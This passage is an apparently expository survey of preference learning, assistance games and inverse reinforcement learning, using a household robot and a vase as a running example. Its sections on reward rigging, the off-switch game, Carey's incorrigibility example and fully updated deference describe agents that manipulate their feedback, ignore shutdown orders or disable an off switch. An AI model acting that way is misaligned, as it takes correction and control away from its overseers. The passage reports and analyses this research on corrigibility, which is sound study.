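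Asking about everything would be tedious, so the robot first works out which answers could matter. It finds the best plan assuming it may change all the features it is unsure about, and lists the ones that plan would change. It then forbids different combinations of those changes, replans, and adds any other features the new plans would change to the list. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch in a home with a carpet, three doors and three boxes. It might dirty the carpet, open one of the doors or move either of two boxes. It would never choose a plan that touches the third box or the outside door, so it doesn't ask about them.

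If it may ask about only $k$ features, the robot picks the question with the smallest *maximum regret*:

$$\min_q\;\max_{q',F}\;\big[u(q',F)-u(q,F)\big]$$

Here $q$ and $q'$ are sets of $k$ features to ask about, $F$ is the set of features that the person doesn't mind the robot changing, and $u(q,F)$ is the value of the robot's best safe plan once it has the answer to $q$.

Suppose the safe route takes 14 steps, the route over the carpet 6 and the route through a closed door 8. The robot may ask one question. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is off limits but the door would have been fine, so it takes the safe route and walks 6 more steps than necessary. If it asks about the door, the worst case is 8 extra steps, so it asks about the carpet. It would do the same even if people almost always object to dirty carpets, because the calculation doesn't include how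 likely each answer is. An agent with a prior learned from other households could probably ask better questions.

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, considers a robot that has no safe plan yet. The robot tries to ask about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets the robot choose the kind of question as well. The robot can ask a person to approve, correct or rank actions, or to demonstrate a safe one. When it asks for an approval or a correction, it can also ask how severe the harm is. It can also track where the person is looking. The robot groups similar states and asks more often about groups where recent answers contradicted its predictions. It favours formats that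 the person is likely to answer and that take little effort, but also tries ones it has rarely used.

In four simulated settings, this method avoided side effects about as well as fixed strategies or better. The best order of formats depended on the setting. Comparing the robot's actions with demonstrations worked better before corrections when the robot was pushing a box, but after them in a room with vases. In a city with puddles and grass, avoiding side effects raised the average cost of reaching the goal to 49, from 36 for a robot that ignored them. All the answers were simulated or came from recordings, and Anand and Saisubramanian assumed that people answer accurately and that the robot knows which formats they prefer.

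### Comparisons with a reason

If Alice prefers one clip of a robot's behaviour to another, her preference alone doesn't show whether the second was dangerous or just slow. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) also ask for the reason. They tested this on a car-racing game in which driving on the grass counted as unsafe.

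The agent first learns a simulator from recordings of earlier drives. A person then drives in the simulator for about five minutes, deliberately making some mistakes, and the system cuts these drives into short clips. The person compares the clips in pairs, saying whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which one is better. Their answer sets a target for the Boltzmann probability of choosing the first clip. The target is 1 if only the first clip is safe, 0.75 if both are safe and the first is better, and 0.5 if they are equally good or both unsafe.

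The target affects how large a penalty the agent learns. A target probability of 0.75 corresponds to a reward difference of $\log 3$, or about 1.1. With a target of 1, training keeps widening the gap between safe and unsafe clips, because no finite difference gives a probability of exactly 1. An ordinary comparison would use a target of 1 in both cases and treat a slow drive as no better than a dangerous one.

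Comparisons with reasons took 7.9 seconds per pair, slightly longer than the 7.4 seconds for comparisons that allowed ties. After 500 pairs, the car spent significantly less time on the grass (p = 0.02), but also covered significantly less of the track (p = 0.006). It slowed down for bends that the other agents took too fast.

When Kazantzidis and colleagues falsified 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, performance fell only slightly. Falsifying answers about safety did much more damage, and the method broke down once more than 15% of those answers were wrong. A second person who labelled the same clips disagreed with the first on about 2% of the safety-critical pairs that both had answered, so the method might still work with ordinary levels of disagreement, although two careful labellers are not much evidence of how often members of the public would disagree.

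When there are several hazards, the targets also determine which are more important to avoid. A car trained to treat potholes as worse than grass drove onto the grass to avoid potholes. Someone still has to choose the targets, much as a designer has to set the size of each penalty.

### An agent that picks its teacher

All these methods treat the person's feedback as evidence, but an agent that is still learning while it acts can also influence what feedback it gets. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whatever career a parent recommends. The reward is 10 for being a banker and 1 for being a doctor. If the child wants a high reward and knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child will ask the mother. The child appears to be learning which career to adopt, but has determined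 the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

A robot could do the same with a vase. Suppose it gives broken vases no weight until Alice objects, and plans to maximise whatever reward it ends up with. It then has a reason to do its fastest work while she is out, because she isn't there to object if a vase breaks.

Armstrong and colleagues give two conditions for preventing this. A learning process is *unriggable* if the reward function that the agent expects to learn, averaged over the possible outcomes, is the same whatever policy it follows. The stronger condition, *uninfluenceable*, requires the right reward to be a fact about the environment that the agent can discover but not change. If $\mu$ is a possible environment and $h$ the agent's history of actions and observations, there must be fixed probabilities $P(R\mid\mu)$ such that

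$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but an unriggable one may still be open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded for winning with that colour. Before the toss, the program can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program reverses the reward.

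They tested the career example on a small grid, where the agent could walk to the mother, to the nearer father, or straight to one of the careers. If it asked nobody, it gave each career a probability of one half. They treated the mother's answer as correct.

| What the agent believes about the answers | What it does | Reward it expects | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Walks to the mother for an answer it can predict, then becomes a banker | 9.5 | 9.5 |
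| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and becomes a banker | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father because he is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| They will agree, but it doesn't know on what | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The process is riggable in the first two rows, unriggable but influenceable in the third, and uninfluenceable in the fourth. In the first row, the agent could have gone straight to the bank for a reward of 9.9, but it wasted steps because its reward depended on having heard the answer.

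The remedy is to define the reward by what the person *would have said* if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. An agent whose goal is to "maximise the reward that will be in this envelope in an hour" can write its own note and put it in the envelope. It gains nothing by doing this if its goal is instead to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. Measured by the correct reward, the agent earned 0.9 in the second row and 5.0 in the third with "go to the mother" as the default.

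The algorithms of Amin and colleagues and of Bajcsy and colleagues largely avoid the problem because their agents plan with their current estimate of the reward and ignore how their actions will change it. They therefore gain nothing by steering the person, but for the same reason they never act in order to learn. An agent that plans its own questions needs some of the foresight that makes manipulation possible.

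The counterfactual remedy also has a drawback. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process which people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable", so designers would have to settle much in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Alice wants to be able to change the robot's reward whenever the robot surprises her, which is hard to reconcile with a reward that the robot's actions cannot influence.

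## A person and a robot as partners: cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

One way to avoid this conflict is to give the robot the fixed goal of maximising Alice's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Her corrections then change only the robot's estimate of her reward, so the robot gains nothing by steering them as long as it models her correctly. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set this up as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is.

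The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach, which can mean doing a task differently from how they normally would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with a robot that had to learn which parts of a grid a person valued. A demonstrator steered the robot for the first half of each run, then the robot restarted from a random place and acted alone. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each measuring closeness to a fixed point on the grid. The robot estimated the weights with maximum entropy IRL, which matches the demonstrator's feature totals.

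"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compared two simulated demonstrators on the same 500 random sets of reward weights. One acted as if alone, and the other tried to teach the robot. In an example with two high-reward spots, the first went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. The teaching demonstrator visited both spots, which gave the robot a much better picture of the reward.

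The main measure was *regret*, the reward the robot lost by planning with its estimate instead of the true weights. The other two were the distance between the estimated and true rewards, and the difference between the routes predicted from each. Teaching did better on all three (F > 962, p < 0.0001). These statistics indicate a very consistent advantage but don't measure its size. On the last two measures, teaching's advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, probably because one demonstration can't convey ten weights as well as three.

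### Why acting well is not the best lesson

Formally, the game is an MDP with two players. The reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter $\theta$ that only the person knows. Each player sees the state and the other's actions. A solution is a pair of policies that maximises the expected total reward:

$$\max_{\pi^H,\pi^R}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big]$$

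Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to illustrate the value of teaching. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. At first, the robot considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. A person who acts as if alone makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that $\theta$ is below 0.5, plans using the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person had made one of each, worth 1, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. The demonstration would have been worth 0.02 less, but the robot's output would have been worth 4.1 more.

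More generally, starting with two staples gives a total of $92(1-\theta)$, and starting with one of each gives 51. So the person should make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. IRL usually assumes that a demonstrator is simply doing the task well, but people who understand how the robot learns have a reason to act differently.

Each player has to allow for what the other knows, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), in which a single planner can't see the whole state. The planner is an imaginary coordinator who knows only what both players can see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule that maps each possible $\theta$ to an action. Only $\theta$ is hidden, so the robot needs to track only the current state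 and its posterior over $\theta$.

The reduced problem is still large. With 5 actions and 10 possible rewards, the coordinator must choose from $5^{10}$ (nearly 10 million) rules at every step. The reduction also assumes that the person and the robot can agree on a plan beforehand, which is unrealistic.

The teaching demonstrator in the experiment therefore used an approximation. It assumed that the robot would match feature totals, and chose the trajectory

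$$\tau^H=\arg\max_\tau\;\big[\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)-\eta\,\lVert\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^2\big]$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ is the trajectory's feature totals, $\phi_\theta$ is the average totals that the robot expects from someone with weights $\theta$, and $\eta$ is the importance of teaching. Suppose two spots have weights of 1 and 0.9, and the robot expects someone with those weights to spend 3 steps at each. Spending 6 steps at the better spot earns 6, but its squared distance from the expected totals is 18. Spending 3 steps there and 2 at the other, with one step lost to walking, earns 4.8 and has a squared distance of 1. With $\eta=0.1$, the scores are 4.2 and 4.7, so the demonstrator visits both.

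This worked best when the robot expected a moderately reliable demonstrator. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many rewards that make the same route optimal. The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, so the experiment measures the value of good teaching but doesn't show whether people would teach this way.

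The robot itself still interpreted each demonstration as if the person were acting alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that this can leave a person unable to correct a robot. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, so someone building B alone might start with either. If the robot gives A a probability of $b$, seeing the person place a side block raises it only to $2b/(1+b)$. A probability of 0.2 rises to 0.33, which still makes B more likely, so the robot adds a top block and finishes B. If the person starts with a top block, the robot adds a side block, which also finishes B, so the person has no way to get A.

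A robot that expects teaching infers that someone who wanted B would have started with the top block, which only B needs. If the person starts with the side block instead, the robot becomes certain that they want A. But a person who wants B and isn't thinking about the robot will start with the side block half the time, and the robot will then build A. The first robot would have built B every time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that expecting teaching still gives people more control. Their argument is most convincing if people know how the robot will interpret them.

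### A reason to leave the off switch alone

A shared reward can also give a robot a reason to let a person stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that could take an action worth $U$ to a person. It can act at once, bypassing its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, so that the person can stop it. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, the gain from waiting is

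$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\big)$$

Suppose the action is worth +10 or −10 with equal probability. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, the same as switching off. A rational person who knows the value allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting for the person to decide is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average. The robot gains 5 by leaving the switch alone, even though nobody programmed it to obey.

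Now suppose the robot believes that the action is good with probability $p$, which is at least a half, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$. Waiting is worth $10(p-e)$ and acting at once is worth $10(2p-1)$, so

$$\Delta=10(1-p-e)$$

The robot gains by waiting only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Person never errs | Errs 10% of the time | Errs 30% | Errs 50% |
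|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| 100% | 0 | −1 | −3 | −5 |

A robot that is certain of a person's preferences gains nothing by letting them decide whether to switch it off if they are perfectly rational, and does worse if they aren't. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version where the person sends the robot a signal about their preferences. It proves that when the person is imperfectly rational, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

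People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To allow for this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a Boltzmann model of the person and a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(\text{person overrules the robot})$$

The slope $\pi'$ measures how strongly the person's decision depends on the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random, for example because of a lightning strike. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty, but designers can't simply make a robot as unsure as possible. In the paper's calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and a strong incentive to wait reduced its usefulness more when it had many actions to choose from.

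The off-switch game gives a robot a reason to ask before taking an action that might have side effects, whereas the worst-case planner in Lavaland kept away from anything unfamiliar. But the robot will wait only if it thinks the action could be either good or bad, so a robot that is certain nobody minds if the vase breaks will break it without asking.

### Errors outside the robot's uncertainty

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that a robot may be certain of something false. In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot score the −50 as +54. It then takes the risky action and ignores an order to shut down, because it scores the action as good whatever the person wants. The person loses 50 in 5% of games,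 which lowers the average payoff by 2.5, more than the other games can add.

Forcing the robot to obey shutdown orders raises the average to +0.9, because the person orders the safe action and shuts down any robot that disobeys. However, the loss returns if the robot can avoid the situation in which the button works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down is also unreliable. A large reward makes even a working robot shut down, while a reward equal to what the robot would otherwise expect fails if avoiding the button brings a trivial benefit. Carey argues for a small, verified shutdown module. It should work even if the rest of the system is faulty, and the robot should have no incentive to remove it.

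Another objection is that once the robot has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer. A robot that foresees this may resist being switched off even while it is still uncertain. AI safety researchers call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. In the first example, if the person errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 4. A robot that could disable its switch, study the person until it knew the action's value and only then decide would expect a value of 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch to use them.

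Defenders of the approach reply that if the robot's prior includes the person's true reward and it learns correctly, a fully informed robot is right to refuse to switch off, because doing so would make the person worse off. On this view, the problem is a bad prior or a bad model of the person. That seems correct, but Carey's objection still applies, because people want an off switch mainly for cases where the model is wrong. A more modest reply is that robots may remain far from fully informed for a long time, and their uncertainty is useful until then. Neth (2025) questions even that in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, because a robot might not value learning, or might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

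The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

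| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average value of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average value is 1.75. So even an assistant that shares the goals of a perfectly rational person should sometimes act without permission.

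If the assistant could say which code it had, always asking would be worth 2. But Garber and colleagues found cases where a partial remedy, such as giving the person more information or allowing a limited exchange of messages, makes the best assistant defer less. A household robot will often know more about its planned route than Alice does, so it should tell her about the vase when it asks permission to cross the room.

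### From paperclips to Minecraft

Researchers now usually call these problems *assistance games*. Earlier work had solved games with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the video game Minecraft with over $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person builds a house, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct change to a block earns both players 1 point, and each wrong change loses them 1 point.

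PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing, probably because most of its early guesses were wrong. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next action, then uses these predictions to search through possible moves. The table shows results with a simulated person.

| Assistant | Share of the house the assistant built | Blocks the person placed or broke |
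|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 200 |
| Best version of PPO | 7% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 27% | 158 |

The assistant significantly reduced the number of actions real players needed. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections: when it had built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. But the penalty for a wrong block is one point, and the block is easy to replace, so these results don't show how such an assistant would treat something irreplaceable.

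*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who both learn over many rounds. Its efficient algorithms guarantee that, in the long run, the pair earns at least $1-1/e$ (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. The assistant sees the reward after every round, but a robot in Alice's home would not.

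When a request is vague, a language-model assistant has to choose between asking a question and acting. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a method that makes this choice much as the robot in the off-switch game does. The assistant lists several guesses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much the answers would improve its next action. It asks a question only if the estimated improvement outweighs the penalty for asking.

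They tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the unstated preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it needed roughly a fifth as many questions. Giving a language model more time to reason was not a substitute for this method. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, reasoning models tended to ask for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased.

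When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions. This makes sense if a correction repairs the mistake, but it can't repair a broken vase, so a household robot would have to penalise actions that cause irreversible damage. In the cooking tasks, REVOIR also asked all its questions before starting work. A robot that worked this way could ask about a vase it expected to find, but not about one it came across while working.

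## A person who does not act on their preferences: errors in the model of the human

A robot that asks good questions still has to interpret what people do, and nearly all the methods so far assume that people choose what they prefer, apart from random slips. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) examines people whose mistakes follow a pattern. In its main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop. When she reaches the shop, she gives in and eats there. Beth has similar preferences but knows her own weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

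A learner that allows only for random mistakes can't correctly explain either walk. Alice passed a closer branch of the same doughnut shop, so her route is a poor one whether she prefers doughnuts or vegetables, and the learner must treat it as noise. Beth's walk looks just like the detour round the vase. If the learner's features include the things along the street, it may infer that she is trying not to disturb something outside the shop.

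### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues model temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which an outcome $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value. Someone who discounts like this may prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

Suppose $k$ is 1. A doughnut is worth 10 when Alice eats it and −8 one step later, and a healthy meal is worth 4 at each of those times. The meal is better overall, by 8 to 2, but her preference changes on the way:

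| Where Alice is | Value of the doughnut to her | Value of the meal to her |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 3 steps from the shop and 5 from the cafe | 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.90 | 4/6 + 4/7 = 1.24 |
| At the shop door, 2 steps from the cafe | 10 − 8/2 = 6.00 | 4/3 + 4/4 = 2.33 |

Unlike Alice, Beth foresees the change, so at the start she compares the doughnut she would otherwise end up with, worth 0.90, with the meal she would get by taking a 7-step route to the cafe that avoids the shop. The meal is worth 4/8 + 4/9, or 0.94, so she takes that route.

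The learner in Evans and colleagues' study starts with a prior over what the person likes, what they believe, how strongly they discount future rewards, how noisy their choices are and whether they foresee their own temptations. It then updates these together by Bayes' rule. From Alice's walk, it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she failed to foresee the temptation. If she failed to foresee it, she must prefer the cafe, but not strongly enough to resist the doughnuts.

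A false belief could also explain Beth's longer route, which passes a noodle shop as well as the cafe. If the noodle shop is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing that, then settled for the cafe. Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain one of the two walks without telling them what the walker liked or knew. The same three kinds of explanation ranked highest for the model and for the people, with false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation in both cases.

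In a final test, 50 people saw the same character eat twice at the doughnut shop and once at the cafe, which the character reached by the long route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the cafe, and 54% of people agreed. Under a model without temptation, the character preferred doughnuts and the cafe visit was noise. The margin of error on the 54% was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. Still, if they had taken the most frequent choice as the favourite, nearly all would have said doughnuts. The character was fictional, so the experiment can't show whether either model recovers a real person's preferences.

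Steinhardt and Evans, in a post for the AI Alignment Forum, give an example in which a learner with the wrong model of a person becomes confident in a false conclusion. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a learner that allows only for random errors in her choices is very confident that she doesn't care about the paper. When she writes it, the learner treats the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it began. A learner that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care. If Alice had instead been putting off moving a vase from a wobbly shelf, the first learner would have concluded within a week that she didn't mind if it fell.

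### Any reward fits any behaviour

Adding known biases to the model helps, but a learner cannot work out the biases from behaviour alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this by describing a person as a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward into a policy, $\pi=p(R)$. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the same policy.

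The vase detour has at least four explanations of this kind:

| The person | Planner | Reward | A robot that maximises this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is rational and values the vase | Picks the best route | −1 per step, −5 for a broken vase | Goes round |
| Is anti-rational and hates the vase | Picks the worst route | +1 per step, +5 for a broken vase | Breaks the vase |
| Has no preferences | Takes the detour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Has no reason to spare the vase |
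| Likes each of their own actions for its own sake | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | Copies the person, with no guidance in a new room |

The Boltzmann formula predicts identical behaviour for the first two people, because reversing the sign of both $\beta$ and the reward leaves their product unchanged. This holds in every room, so watching them in more rooms doesn't help tell them apart, although it can help with the basic ambiguity of rewards.

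If a robot knows nothing about the planner, the process that turns a person's preferences into actions, it can't choose a policy that rules out a large loss. For any policy it follows, there is a reward function that fits the person's behaviour and under which the robot's loss is at least half of the largest loss possible.

The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and show that this fails too:

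1. Take a program that produces the true planner and reward. A few more lines run the planner on the reward and output the person's policy.
2. A few more lines turn that policy into one of the useless explanations, such as a planner that always outputs it and a reward of zero.
3. So the useless explanations are at most slightly more complex than the true one. The reversed explanation needs only two minus signs.

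They also argue, but don't prove, that the true explanation is more complex than the useless ones, because it must describe human biases in detail. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems larger for chocolate than for wine. The proof shows only that the true explanation can't be much simpler than the useless ones. It could still be slightly simpler, and which is simpler may depend on the programming language.

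### Assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People do it every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. The paper calls these *normative assumptions* and proposes building a small set of them into the learner. Some are easy to defend, such as the assumption that somebody who always walks round a vase is not trying, and failing, to break it.

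Other cases are harder. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would carry on smoking even if a perfect treatment for addiction existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour very well, and no amount of further observation would count against it. Most people would still want an assistant not to offer him cigarettes. We could assume that choices people make after careful thought reflect their values better than other choices. That seems reasonable, but turning it into an algorithm means deciding what counts as careful thought.

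A learner could get its model of the person from data instead of having it built in. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews work on both approaches. One group tried to learn the model of the person and the reward in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties. Another group built in biases from the psychology literature and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves.

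Sometimes observing a person in better-chosen situations can replace a better model of the person. If the short way certainly breaks the vase and Alice walks 2 extra steps to avoid it, the robot learns only that the vase is worth more than 2 steps to her. If the short way is only risky, and she switches to the detour once the chance of breakage passes 10%, the robot can infer that the vase is worth 20 steps, because 10% of 20 is 2. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that, for single yes-or-no decisions, greater uncertainty makes the person's trade-off easier to identify, and can reveal it exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally. In the vase example, though, the robot would need to know how risky Alice thought each trip was.

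### Which errors are harmless

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters which errors a learner can get away with. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the standard models. Let $f$ be the learner's model of how a reward produces behaviour, and $g$ the way the person really behaves. The learner sees $g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward, and settles on some reward $R_h$ that would produce the same behaviour under $f$. The model $f$ is *robust* to this error if, for all rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$,

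$$f(R_1)=g(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\;R_1\equiv R_2$$

The symbol $\equiv$ can mean that two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that $f$ and $g$ differ, that $f$ gives an equivalent reward when there is no error, and that the person never behaves in a way that is impossible under $f$.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
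|---|---|---|
| The person is optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, as long as the best actions remain the likeliest and every action is possible | A wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

Assuming that a person acts optimally is fragile because the learner takes whatever the person does as the best thing to do. If Alice habitually cuts a corner that she would be better off avoiding, the learned reward will favour cutting it. A Boltzmann learner requires only that she take the better path more often than any other.

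A wrong $\beta$ is harmless because it only rescales the reward. If Alice's $\beta$ is 0.5 and the learner assumes 1, it infers −0.5 per step and −2.5 for the vase instead of −1 and −5. This halves every weight but leaves the trade-off between steps and vases unchanged.

But the error matters if the learner fixes one weight in advance, as the earlier examples did with −1 per step. From Alice's choices between a 4-step and a 6-step route, the learner then infers a vase weight of −3.5 instead of −5. Both weights favour the detour in that room. In another room, where the detour adds 4 steps, a robot using −3.5 would break the vase, while Alice would take the detour.

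None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor or in the *dynamics*, the probabilities of moving between states. For example, squeezing past the vase is assumed to break it half the time. If the reward can depend on whether the vase breaks, Alice's behaviour reveals only the average reward for attempting the squeeze. An average of −10 fits a reward of −20 for breaking the vase and 0 for sparing it, but it also fits +2,000 for breaking it and −2,020 for sparing it. If the vase really breaks 60% of the time, the first pair of rewards averages −12 and the second averages +392, which makes the squeeze look very attractive.

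A wrong discount factor creates a similar problem. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 can't distinguish a reward $R$ from $R+0.99\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ assigns any number to each state, $s$ is the current state and $s'$ is the next one. At that discount factor, the extra terms cancel from one step to the next. If the true discount factor is 0.98, $0.01\,\Phi(s')$ remains at every step. If $\Phi$ is −1,000 whenever the vase is whole and 0 otherwise, the remainder is a penalty of 10 for each step that the vase stays whole.

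In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that for any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, there is no guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward and the true one is below 0.5. On their scale, 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and unrelated rewards score about 0.5. In 2023, they had expected a nearly correct discount factor to lead to nearly correct behaviour.

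Small errors in the observed behaviour itself can be even worse, with no guarantee of any distance below 1 between the learned and true rewards. A person who very slightly prefers the vase whole behaves almost exactly like one who very slightly prefers it broken, so a tiny error can make the learner confuse the two. Their rewards are exact opposites on this scale, but the result is less alarming than it sounds because neither would lose much if the robot got it wrong.

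These are all worst-case results, so a single contrived pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee, even if the learner would do well on nearly every reward that people have. With a prior that keeps weights small, the learner would never select a reward of +2,000 for breaking a vase. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidate rewards can remove such pairs, as long as the true reward remains among the candidates. If the model is robust on a set of rewards that contains the true one with 95% probability, and the learner considers only that set, its answer will be close to the truth at least 95% of the time.

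The theorems therefore show that behaviour alone can't protect IRL against a slightly wrong discount factor, so the protection has to come from the prior and the choice of features. They don't show that IRL usually fails in this case. Skalse and Abate also prove that, even with a perfect model of the person, a learned reward can't guarantee the right policy once the dynamics change, for example because somebody has polished the floor. They later recommend, among other measures, checking learned rewards carefully and planning as if the reward may be wrong, for instance with the impact penalties of Krakovna and colleagues.

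### When no feature can express "vase"

Restricting the candidate reward functions is dangerous if it excludes the true one. If the robot has no feature for vases, it can only explain a person's detour around a vase by something else, such as a preference for longer routes. Keeping a posterior over the candidates doesn't help, because it only gives their probabilities relative to each other, not how well any of them explains the behaviour.

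*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) detects this situation by having the robot infer $\beta$ along with the weights. The method fixes the overall size of the weights so that values of $\beta$ are comparable. If every candidate reward needs a low $\beta$ to fit the behaviour, the person looks almost random under all of them, and the robot probably lacks the feature the person cares about.

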